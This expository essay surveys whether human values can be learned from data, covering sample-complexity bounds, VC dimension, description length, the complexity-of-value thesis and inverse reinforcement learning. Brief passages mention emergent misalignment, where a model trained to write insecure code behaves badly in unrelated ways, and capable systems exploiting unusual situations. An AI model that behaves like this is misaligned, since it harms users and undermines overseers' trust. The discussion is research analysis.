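Zadimoghaddam and Roth restrict the class much further, to linear utility functions, which give each good a fixed value per unit. Suppose Marta spends money on boat trips at 30 euros and museum visits at 10, and she takes all the boat trips on offer before visiting any museum. A boat trip must be worth at least three museum visits to her. If boat trips rise to 50 euros and she goes to the museums first, a boat trip is worth at most five visits. The ratio of the two values is therefore between 3 and 5, and the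 learner can predict which she will buy first unless the ratio of prices also falls in that range. More observations shrink the range until the price ratio rarely falls inside it.

Their algorithm does this for every pair of goods. For $n$ goods, with δ as both the error and the failure probability, it needs on the order of $n^2 \ln(n^2/\delta)/\delta$ observations. For ten goods and a δ of 5%, that is around 15,000, ignoring constant factors. In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) gave an efficient algorithm that needs a number of observations proportional to the number of goods, and proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Their algorithm also works when the shopper fits the linear model only most of the time. They found that some other classes of utility function are even easier to learn. If a person values goods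 only in fixed proportions, such as one pair of skis to one pair of boots, the number of observations needed doesn't grow with the number of goods.

### More realistic theories can need more data

Basu and Echenique compare three theories of how people choose between bets when they do not know the probabilities. Each bet's payoff depends on which of several "states of the world" is the real one.

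| Theory | How the person values a bet | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average payoff, using one set of probabilities | Grows in proportion to the number of states |
| Choquet expected utility | A kind of average in which the weights on events need not add up as probabilities do | Grows exponentially: over 250 for 10 states and over 180,000 for 20 |
| Max–min expected utility | The lowest average payoff across a whole set of probability distributions | Infinite for three or more states |

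Economists developed the second and third theories because expected utility cannot account for people who prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. The extra flexibility makes the theories more realistic but harder to learn. These figures understate the difficulty, since Basu and Echenique treat only the person's beliefs as unknown and assume that each extra unit of payoff is worth the same.

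Restricting the class of preferences can make a theory learnable. Max–min preferences become learnable if the person considers only a limited number of extreme distributions (the corners of the set). Another option is the Hurwicz criterion, which scores a bet by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension and Learnability of the Hurwicz Decision Criterion* (Nunez and Schneider, 2024) shows that it is learnable and gives a fast algorithm for it. Limiting the number of parameters isn't always enough, however. The rule "answer yes when $\sin(\omega x)$ is positive" has a single parameter, ω, but infinite VC dimension, because high enough frequencies can fit any pattern of answers at suitably chosen points. Researchers usually can't look up a model's VC dimension either, because it is known for very few economic models (*How Flexible is that Functional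 Form?*, 2020).

For choices over time, the right restriction on the utility function can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Chase and Prasad study a person who chooses between plans that pay different amounts on each of $T$ days. If each day can have its own weight, the VC dimension is between $T-1$ and $T+1$, even if later days must count for less. If the person instead discounts exponentially, each day's delay multiplies the value of a payoff by the same factor. The difference in value between two plans is then a polynomial in that factor. As the factor varies, the person's choice can flip only where the polynomial is zero, which happens at most $T-1$ times. For $n$ pairs of plans there are at most $n(T-1)$ flips, so there are at most $n(T-1)+1$ patterns of answers (again leaving ties aside). Shattering the pairs requires $2^n$ patterns. With 365 days and 13 pairs, there are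 at most 4,733 of the 8,192 patterns required, so the VC dimension is at most 12, compared with at least 364 for separate weights. In general it grows with the logarithm of the number of days, as it does for two other common models, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

A learner can need even fewer examples if it chooses its own questions, rather than being given pairs as in the PAC framework. Chase and Prasad show that such a learner can find a single discount factor by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, so seven questions are enough to estimate it to within 0.01.

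### Recovering the function itself

A learner can predict choices well without recovering the utility function. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, give an example that works even when the person's utility function is unique up to its unit and zero point. Dividing Marta's utility function by 2, 3, 4 and so on gives a sequence of functions that all rank the holidays correctly, but the sequence approaches a function that is zero everywhere, which represents a person who is indifferent between all holidays. Requiring the functions to have the same overall size does not solve the problem, because adding a constant to each one can keep its size the same while the differences between holidays still shrink to zero.

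Recovery is possible under stronger conditions. Chambers and colleagues consider noisy choices between options with $D$ numerical features. They assume that more of everything is a known direction of improvement or that utility changes at a limited rate, that the choices sample the whole domain, and that the person is always more likely, by some minimum amount, to choose what they prefer. For the limited-rate case, they measure each option's utility by the bundle with equal amounts of every feature that the person likes exactly as much. With high probability, the gap between the estimated and true functions is then at most of order

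$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{1/D}$$

after $n$ choices, if the VC dimension is finite. Under this bound, halving the gap takes 4 times as much data with one feature, 16 times with two, and about a million times with ten. PAC learning looks much cheaper partly because it only counts wrong predictions. It doesn't require the learned utilities to be close to the true ones across the whole domain.

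Recovering only a person's ranking of options requires less than recovering the utility function. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) proves that if a learner picks the preference that contradicts the fewest observed choices, its estimate approaches the person's true preference as the data grow. The learner doesn't need to know how likely each mistake is, as long as mistakes are rarer than correct choices. The main condition is that wherever the person ranks one option at least as high as another, some nearby pair has a strict ranking, which rules out broad regions of indifference. Preferences must be complete but need not be transitive.

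### From description length to data

The counting formula can also turn description length, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, into a number of examples. There are only $2^K$ strings of $K$ bits, so at most that many functions have a $K$-bit program. If the target function is one of them and the examples contain no mistakes, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

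Suppose the program is a million bits long, about the size of a small photograph, with an error of 1% and a failure probability of 5%. Then

$$m \ge \frac{693{,}147 + 3}{0.01} \approx 69{,}300{,}000.$$

Someone who answered a question every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 66 years to supply that many examples. The length of the program accounts for nearly all of them, at 69 examples per bit. Cutting the failure probability from 5% to one in a billion would add fewer than 2,000 examples. How many bits human values take is a separate question, but a program ten times as long would need about ten times as many examples.

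The formula doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the program. A learner that tested every candidate would have to try $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ programs. Even short programs can be hard to find. A cipher with a 256-bit key has a very short description once the method is public, and the formula gives about 18,000 examples for learning to predict one bit of its output. But good ciphers are designed so that nobody can work out the key from examples in a reasonable time. A model's structure can make the search practical. For the three discounting models, Chase and Prasad point to an algorithm that finds a preference consistent with the data reasonably fast.

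Noise can also be expensive. If no program fits all the answers, the learner has to pick the one with the fewest errors, and a lucky bad program can look better than a good one. The standard bound for getting within ε of the best program in the class has $\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator, along with a factor of 2:

$$m \ge \frac{2\,(K\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With the same numbers, this comes to about 14 billion examples. That figure allows for any kind of noise, and some kinds may need fewer. No amount of data corrects systematic mistakes, since the best-fitting program will reproduce them.

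Finally, the 1% error is an average over the distribution that produced the examples, so it has the same weakness as the scores of the two self-driving systems. All the errors may concern one rare kind of outcome, and a machine could later make that kind of outcome common.

### Are human values unlearnable?

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that because human values are contradictory, "it is possible that they would be unlearnable" from a manageable number of examples. Even if an algorithm could learn them, the problem might be NP-complete or harder, in which case no known method could solve it quickly in general. Yampolskiy adds that in practice we can only learn functions that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and quotes Valiant as saying that only certain simple classes of these are known to be learnable.

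Contradictory values can still be learnable. The 2019 theorem of Chambers and colleagues covers preferences that run in a circle, provided they meet its other conditions. In *On the learnability of majority rule*, Salant (2007) studies small committees that decide between pairs of options by majority vote, as Marta, Ben and Chloe did when their votes formed a cycle. An observer cannot always predict a committee's next decision exactly from its past ones, but approximate prediction takes relatively few examples. A learner can therefore learn a circular preference well enough to predict it, but no amount of data will give a machine a utility function to maximise, because a circular preference has none.

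The argument from computation is harder to dismiss. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases in a family of problems that grow without limit, so it does not show that one particular person's values are hard to learn. People make value judgements in seconds, which suggests that a computer could evaluate at least those judgements efficiently. But ciphers are also efficient to evaluate, and they are still infeasible to learn from examples. To show that values are unlearnable in this way, Yampolskiy would have to show that they resemble a cipher more than they resemble a discount rate or a set of weights. The paper does not settle this, and it hedges its claims with "possible" and "may".

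*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a much stronger claim, that achieving safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao assumes that AI systems can represent a huge variety of behaviours, that a system is safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any possible input, that more error never means less risk, and that society tolerates less error as systems become more capable. Yao also argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, but that only somebody with a complete list could provide the examples needed to teach them. The holiday example is a counterexample to this claim about who can provide the examples. Marta can choose between holidays without being able to state her weights, and 993 of her choices are enough to predict nearly all the others, including choices between holidays that nobody has listed.

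Several of Yao's theorems rest on how rare safe behaviour is among all possible behaviours. For a system that answers yes or no to inputs of $m$ bits, there are $2^{2^m}$ possible functions. If exactly one is safe, then with 10 bits the safe fraction is about one in $10^{308}$. Rarity raises the number of examples needed by less than this fraction suggests, because that number depends on the fraction's logarithm. The target in the 69-million-example calculation was far rarer, one of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ functions. Learning becomes hopeless when the inputs are long and every function is equally likely, since the answer to one input then carries no information about any other. Yao's own example of a uniquely safe function, however, always outputs 0, and so has about the shortest description a function can have.

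In another theorem, the safe policies have a prior probability of exactly zero, so no finite amount of data can make them likely. This conclusion holds only because the prior is zero. A learner that starts by giving each $K$-bit program a probability of $2^{-K}$ gives the target a tiny but positive probability, and the description-length formula measures how much data it needs to overcome that low prior.

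Yao defends the starting point with a proof that safe settings of a neural network have zero volume among all possible settings. The proof shows only that some change to any safe setting makes the network less safe, which doesn't imply zero volume. Every number above 1 has smaller numbers next to it, for example, but the numbers above 1 still fill an interval. If safety changes continuously with the settings, as the proof assumes, then a network that is safer than required remains safe under every small enough change. Yao also supports the zero-volume claim with an experiment that sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, but 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%.

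The argument about rare disasters is stronger. A learner needs millions of cases to have a good chance of seeing an event that happens once in a million. Yao also holds that a highly capable system may need an error rate of one in a billion, and at that rate the formula for a million-bit target gives nearly 700 trillion examples. This is a serious obstacle for a learner that only sees examples as they naturally occur. But a learner can also ask people about disasters that have never happened, and infer the answers from what else they value, as de Font-Reaulx proposed for the scorpion in the bedroom. The learner of a single discount factor would need only about 30 questions to reach a precision of one in a billion if it could choose them itself, though nobody has shown that choosing questions would reduce the number needed this much for human values as a whole.

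Yao's most direct claim about complexity is that safety consists of so many independent and arbitrary rules, such as laws and taboos, that no feasible network could store them all alongside its other abilities. If so, $K$ would be enormous. But Yao doesn't estimate the length of the rules or the capacity of a network in the proof, and elsewhere in the paper calls safety "a highly compressible concept".

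Yao anticipates the objection that the argument concerns the worst case, and replies that capable systems search for unusual situations and exploit them, which makes the worst case normal. This is a good reason to distrust a guarantee that holds only on average over the training distribution. But the theorems about rarity assume a different worst case, in which the target could be any function. A powerful optimiser can find the inputs on which a learned function is wrong, but its search does not make human values harder to learn.

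## How complex are human values?

Learning a target function with a description length of $K$ bits to within 1% error takes about 69 error-free examples per bit. To apply this estimate to human values, we need to know $K$. Researchers disagree about whether it is small or enormous, partly because they are measuring different things.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that human values have no short description. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that on this view a programmer would have to write a large amount of data into an AI system's utility function for the system to do the right thing without ever looking at humans again.

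The case that human values are complex starts with the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A sceptic may reply that most of these are means to happiness. Arbital argues that a weak happiness maximiser might well promote freedom, because a little more freedom usually makes a person a little happier. A powerful one would find something more effective, such as creating a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Anyone who objects to that outcome values freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

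Arbital contrasts values with reasoning about facts, which seems to have a simple core, namely a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Natural selection equipped people to find fruit trees and work out who was plotting against them, and the same abilities later allowed them to develop general relativity. If values have no such simple core, a machine that handles a varied set of moral problems well may still fail on a new one.

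Arbital also argues from counting that we should initially doubt any proposal to reduce all of human value to one principle. No method can compress most 1,000-byte strings by even ten bytes. Arbital puts the compressible fraction below one in 1,024, and the true figure is below one in $10^{23}$. But the count applies to strings picked at random, which human values were not. By the same argument, a table of the planets' positions over a thousand years would seem unlikely to be compressible, yet Newton's laws compress it to about a page. The record of failed reductions, from Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce value to pleasure onwards, is better evidence that human values are complex.

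According to Arbital, nobody can settle the complexity thesis without first settling what values are. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* noted that complexity fits naturally with the view that value depends on human nature, whereas people who think moral truths hold independently of us tend to expect simple ones. The commenter cited a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers leaned towards moral realism and 27.7% against it. This is weak support for simplicity because, as the commenter also said, most of those realists think moral facts are natural facts, and these could be as messy as any others. In any case, a value learner tries to approximate what people value, which may be complicated even if the moral truth is simple.

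The thesis is often confused with the fragility of value, the claim that small errors in a machine's values would be disastrous. An older wiki entry, also titled *Complexity of value*, compares fragility to dialling nine of a friend's ten phone digits correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the friend. The two claims are independent, since a ten-digit number takes only 34 bits to store but is useless with one wrong digit, while a photograph takes a million bits or more and is still recognizable with thousands of wrong pixels.

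Complex values need not lead to a complex future. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* imagines an alien with every human value plus an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with a substance that feels pleasure. Until the alien can act on that wish, it lives much as we do. If it hands its values to a superintelligent machine, the machine fills the universe with that substance. Most human values may similarly be easy to satisfy with a galaxy's resources, in which case the few that are not would determine how the remaining resources are used. A machine might need to learn only those few. As the post says, this works only if the total value of an outcome is the sum of how well it satisfies each value. If one value multiplies the others, leaving it out also changes how much the others count. Some values probably do work this way. For example, friendship and beauty may be worth nothing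 in a world where nobody is conscious.

### Three measures of complexity

"Complex" can mean at least three things here, and they give different answers even for Marta's holidays.

| Measure | What it counts | For Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits in the shortest program that computes the function from scratch | The weights, plus a program that works out how quiet a place is |
| Number of dimensions | Separate features the function depends on | Two: price and quietness |
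| Conditional description length | Bits still needed by a machine that already has some background knowledge | Ten, if the machine can already measure price and quietness |

Ten bits specify one of the 1,024 possible weights for quietness. The program that computes quietness would be far longer than ten bits, since it has to account for traffic, thin walls and the neighbours' dog.

A function can have few dimensions and a long description. If Marta also cares whether the other guests are good company, her function gains only one dimension, but a program that recognises good company could be longer than the rest of her function. Conversely, a function that adds up the populations of a thousand villages has a thousand dimensions but can be written in one line.

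Description length also depends on how much computing the program may do. Arbital notes that a very short program might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories until something like humanity appears. This program would be useless in practice and would create and discard billions of thinking beings. Arbital therefore restricts the thesis to methods that people could feasibly and acceptably use.

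### Do values pass through a narrow channel?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026) argues that human values must be simpler than they look. Evolution works through small genetic changes. Such a change can usefully adjust a motive, such as fear or hunger, only if motives run through a few narrow channels in the brain. On this view, a person's brain compresses many considerations into $k$ numbers, with $k$ perhaps around ten. The compression loses information, which would explain why people's values seem inconsistent. The essay concludes that this inconsistency is a good sign, because a target with few dimensions may be learnable.

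To show how much the dimensions matter, the essay uses a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider an expert, such as a driver, whose reward function is a weighted sum of $k$ known features. The learner watches $m$ demonstrations, estimates the expert's average discounted total of each feature, and looks for a policy with nearly the same totals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most ε, provided that

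$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where γ is the discount factor. The essay sets ε to 0.1, γ to 0.99 and δ to 0.05. For ten features,

$$m \ge \frac{20}{0.001^2}\,\ln 400 \approx 120 \text{ million},$$

and for a thousand features the same calculation gives about 21 billion. The essay says that if learning complex values needs at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed".

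Abbeel and Ng write that "it suffices" for $m$ to be this large, so their formula gives a number that is always enough, but far fewer may do. To show that complex values are out of reach, the essay would need a lower bound, which is a proof that no method can succeed with fewer.

The essay also describes an ε of 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε in the theorem is in units of total reward. Each step's reward is at most 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the total can reach 100, which makes 0.1 a tolerance of 0.1%. A 10% tolerance requires an ε of 10, which divides both figures by 10,000.

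A better analysis also removes most of the gap between ten and a thousand features. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire proved a bound for a similar algorithm in which $k$ appears only inside the logarithm. The sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so if every feature's estimate is within some margin, the estimate of the total reward is within the same margin, however many features there are. Extra features matter only because each adds another chance of an unlucky estimate. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believe the same improvement applies to the original algorithm.

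| Demonstrations that are enough | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, tolerance 0.1% | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, tolerance 10% | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, tolerance 10% | 11,000 | 19,000 |

(The last row ignores errors from other sources, such as imperfect planning.)

Even these numbers can be very pessimistic. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 16,384 squares with 64 features, for which the essay's settings would imply a billion demonstrations were needed. It came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator, the algorithm needed only two minutes of demonstration to imitate each of five driving styles, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. These were easy cases, though. In the grid, only about one feature in ten affected the reward on average.

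Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learns to perform as well as the expert, but they state that it may never recover the expert's reward function. The number of demonstrations it needs is therefore not a measure of how many are needed to learn what the expert values.

The essay expresses confidence "in the direction" of its claim but not "in the numbers", which is about right. A learner that predicts choices between pairs of options needs more examples as the number of features grows. A weighted sum of $k$ features has a VC dimension of $k$, so by the formula for the best possible sample size, reaching an error of 1% takes on the order of 1,300 choices with ten features and 100,000 with a thousand, or 77 times as many. Collecting 100,000 answers would take a large survey, but it is feasible.

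### What a lifetime adds

The narrow channel from the genes to the brain limits only what people inherit. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so it can carry at most about six billion bits of information about values. The inherited part may be far smaller. The essay cites an estimate by Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models the brain's motivational circuits, that the part of the brainstem that steers behaviour would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Three thousand lines of forty characters come to about a million bits, the length used in the earlier calculation of 69 million examples.

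A commenter on the essay objected that values also depend on a lifetime of experience. An AI system with a simple training objective can learn complicated things from complicated data, and so can a brain with simple built-in rewards. For example, de Font-Reaulx lists wanting Liverpool to score among the things people value, and people don't inherit that desire in their genes. The length of the reward function therefore puts no useful limit on the length of the values a person ends up with.

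*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) goes further and proposes that values are mainly linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns largely from language and then links to behaviour through simpler reward signals. If so, most of the content of a value such as fairness comes from what other people say, and very little comes through the genetic bottleneck. The post describes itself as speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects", but the objection depends only on the weaker premise that upbringing shapes what people care about.

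Even with experience, values are limited in complexity because they have to fit in a brain along with everything else the person knows. The commenter thought values were not particularly simple, but "not so big they eat up all spare capacity".

### The dimensions of preference data

The bottleneck essay proposes testing whether a person's values have few dimensions by asking them to make many value-related comparisons and measuring how quickly a model learns to predict the next one. If there are about ten dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. The result would depend heavily on the questions, though. In a survey about holidays, predictions might stop improving early because holidays have few dimensions, even if values have many.

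Data from chatbot training give the essay some support. The essay quotes two papers that use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most and ranks them. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* split people's preferences between replies into 2,048 directions. Within the top 100, most of the directions that predicted preferences well were in the first 40. *Alignment is Localized* examined what preference training had changed inside a model and found that four components, which accounted for about 15% of the total variance, reproduced nearly all of the training's effect on the model's behaviour.

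These numbers are small, but they cover only which of two chatbot replies people prefer, a narrow part of what they care about. The method also ranks directions by how much the data varies along them. A value that matters greatly but only in rare situations would therefore rank near the bottom, just as rare hazards barely affected the scores of the two self-driving systems. Discarding the lower-ranked directions could remove the aversion to catastrophe while keeping formatting preferences, such as a liking for bullet points.

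Another commenter pointed to research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. One or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control this, which suggests that the model represents good and bad in a very small space. A second commenter replied that the same is probably true of elephants. A model may have a single direction that tracks how much the current text is about elephants, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it that one number, because the number is meaningful only to a recipient that already has the concept of an elephant.

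The first commenter accepted this and proposed measuring how much of a model's weights deal with goodness. If a model with eight billion parameters has a decent approximation of goodness, then that approximation fits in eight gigabytes, along with everything else the model encodes. But eight gigabytes is 64 billion bits, ten times the size of the genome, so this is little evidence that goodness is simple. Counting dimensions does not measure description length, because the single direction has a short description only when the rest of the model is given.

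### Complexity given background knowledge

How much shorter a description gets with background knowledge can be measured, at least roughly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, did this for language models. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the idea that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict vast amounts of text, and that later training merely brings this knowledge out. To make this precise, they define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $s$, given a model with weights θ, as

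$$C(T_s \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length of } P : P \text{ scores at least } s \text{ on } T \text{ when it can use } \theta\}.$$

No algorithm can compute this minimum, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on it, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs. Some give the model a compressed prompt, some train it on a few compressed examples, and others make small changes to its weights. A program's length includes its code and all its data, but not the model or standard software libraries.

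On primary-school maths problems, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as this paragraph, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale. These gains depended on knowledge the models already had from pre-training. When the smaller model started from random weights, its best maths score was 1.1%, against 67.6% after pre-training.

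Complexity also rose steeply with the target score. Raising Olmo3-32B's score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long. A smaller model's maths scores kept rising until the program reached around 50 billion bits. So a task's complexity can be stated only for a given level of performance, and the same must be true of values.

The counting argument from learning theory also applies to programs that run on top of a fixed model, since there are only $2^K$ such programs with $K$ bits. If 4,358 bits could specify a person's values to a suitable model, about 300,000 error-free examples would be enough to learn them, instead of 69 million. Nobody has measured how many bits a person's values require. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could score maths and translation against known answers, but scoring values would require the function that the machine is supposed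 to learn.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) give more direct evidence that background knowledge helps with learning values. They collected people's value judgements of actions described in text, along with judgements by people and several language models of how similar the actions were. They then trained agents that repeatedly chose an action and received a reward based on the human value judgements. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's made safer choices while learning and generalised better. The result held for morality and for ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. One would expect this if much of the difficulty lies in knowing which situations are alike. A learner that groups white lies with surprise parties will extend one judgement correctly to many cases, instead of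 having to learn each case separately as it would if it grouped them by word count.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky's thesis, which is about a machine that receives no further information from humans. A pre-trained language model has already received an enormous amount of information from humans. It is a separate question whether that information includes human values and, if so, whether a short program can extract them.

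### Predicting one value from another

De Font-Reaulx rejects outright the idea that values are irreducibly complex, and proposes inferring some values from others through their links as means and ends. People make such inferences even about strangers. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, for example, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

The proposal comes with a formula. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

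$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

The impact of $o$ on $x$ is the expected value of what happens with $x$ if $o$ occurs, minus the expected value if it does not. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −10 and not having it 0. She thinks a vaccination would cut her risk this winter from 20% to 5%. The impact is then −0.5 minus −2, or 1.5. If the sore arm has an intrinsic value of −0.5, she values the vaccination at 1. A machine given how much she dislikes the flu and what she believes about vaccines could predict this without having observed any of her choices about vaccination.

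An ordinary utility function would record that Miriam values both the vaccination and her health, but not that she values the vaccination because of her health. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is why researchers have overlooked this structure. Using it, describing her preferences over ten thousand outcomes might require only ten intrinsic values and a causal model of how the outcomes affect those ten things. This moves complexity from the values to the causal model, which would be very long but would consist mostly of facts about the world that a machine can learn without asking anyone what they value.

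How much it moves depends on how often $r(o)$ is zero. If a vet has made a scorpion completely harmless and Macron's cousin still doesn't want it in the bedroom, the aversion was never just a means to health, and the machine needs another intrinsic value to account for it. Arbital's argument about freedom and happiness applies the same test to Frankena's list, and many items seem to fail it. The two positions are therefore closer than they sound, because most of what people want may be predictable from a list of ends, as de Font-Reaulx argues, and that list may be long, as Yudkowsky argues.

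The difference between means and ends matters most for powerful machines. In the options people ordinarily face, means and ends occur together, so a learner that mistakes one for the other will rarely choose wrongly. A machine that can find new means will have options where one occurs without the other, and there the same mistake can lead it to choose wrongly.

### Are there too many outcomes to list?

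In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that a complete utility function is "fundamentally *impossible*", however values are structured. A shopper choosing a product might consider its price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability, and would keep thinking of more criteria. Even with a fixed list of 24, the shopper would have to score each option on every criterion, weigh the criteria against each other, and allow for their interactions. These interactions make the number of possible outcomes too large for any physical computer to evaluate them all.

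The number of possible outcomes does explode, but a function doesn't need a separate entry for each one. If each of Heylighen's 24 criteria is simply met or not met, there are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, combinations, and a table of utilities would need an entry for every one. A weighted sum needs 24 numbers, or 300 if it also includes a term for the interaction of every pair of criteria. The whole table would be necessary only if each combination's value were unrelated to all the others. Marta's function has two weights and covers infinitely many holidays, and it computes the utility of each one only when needed.

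People are a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. A person has a finite brain but can react to almost any outcome described to them, including ones that have never occurred, so a finite mechanism can produce reactions to an unlimited range of outcomes.

A weaker version of Heylighen's argument still holds. With 300 yes-or-no features there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so a machine cannot check them all to be sure of finding the best. This limits every agent's search for good outcomes, whatever its goals. Heylighen also argues that people cannot write their values down because they are unaware of many of them. This is a good argument against hand-written utility functions, but value learning starts from the same premise, and Heylighen too expects machines to pick up values that nobody has programmed.

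## Can a person's values be recovered from their behaviour?

People who can't write their values down still act on them, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the values from the actions. It starts with a policy and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high total reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem to computer science in 2000, though economists had been working on much the same problem since the 1980s. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on that function improved route quality by 16% to 24%. The method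 is clearly useful, but it is less clear that the reward functions it recovers represent what people value.

### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of the differences between them are harmless. As with utilities, the unit and zero point are arbitrary. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these ambiguities representational and set them aside.

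Other ambiguities arise because the person has faced too few different choices. A man who walks home past a bakery every day may like the bakery, or it may just be on the shortest route. If the council closed that street for a week, his detour would show which. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to design the environments can remove all ambiguity of this kind with a small (logarithmic) number of experiments, provided that the person behaves optimally in each one. The variety of environments matters more here than the amount of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts, and finds that even unlimited feedback from one leaves more candidate rewards than feedback from the other.

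Researchers usually assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which makes behaviour more informative, because the frequency of each slip reflects its cost. Even then, if $r$ fits the behaviour, so does

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and $h$ is any function of states. It is as if somebody paid the person $h$ on arriving in each place and took the same amount back when they left. The payments cancel over a journey, so they don't affect behaviour. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains however rich the data from one environment are.

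Rewards that fit a person's behaviour perfectly can still predict it wrongly when the environment changes. Suppose a commuter turns left at a junction on 95% of mornings because that road leads to a bridge, and her office is on the other side. According to Rawat and Rust, a learner can always fit such behaviour perfectly by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. Turning left then gets ln 0.95, or −0.05, and turning right gets ln 0.05, or −3.00. With these rewards, every place has a value of exactly zero as a starting point, so it makes no difference where a road leads. If the bridge closes, the commuter will turn right, but the fitted rewards still predict that she turns left 95% of the time.

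Observing the same person in a different environment also helps. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. Economists more often assume they know the reward of one action in each state, for example that a reader who gives up on a serial gets zero afterwards. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people do under new conditions. They also describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of simulated four-legged robots. A robot trained by imitation then failed completely, while one whose training had separated the reward from the environment learned to crawl.

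### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

All these remedies assume the planner is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where it is unknown. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where the reward function $R$ assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and the planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, but is assumed to know all of it, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation would provide no new information.

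**Theorem.** For any policy π and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

**Proof.** Let $p$ be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out a single reward function. The planner in the proof is absurd, but it fits the data as well as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann write out three such degenerate pairs, each of which reproduces the person's policy exactly:

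- $(p_\pi, 0)$ combines the indifferent planner, which always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$ combines the greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ combines the anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

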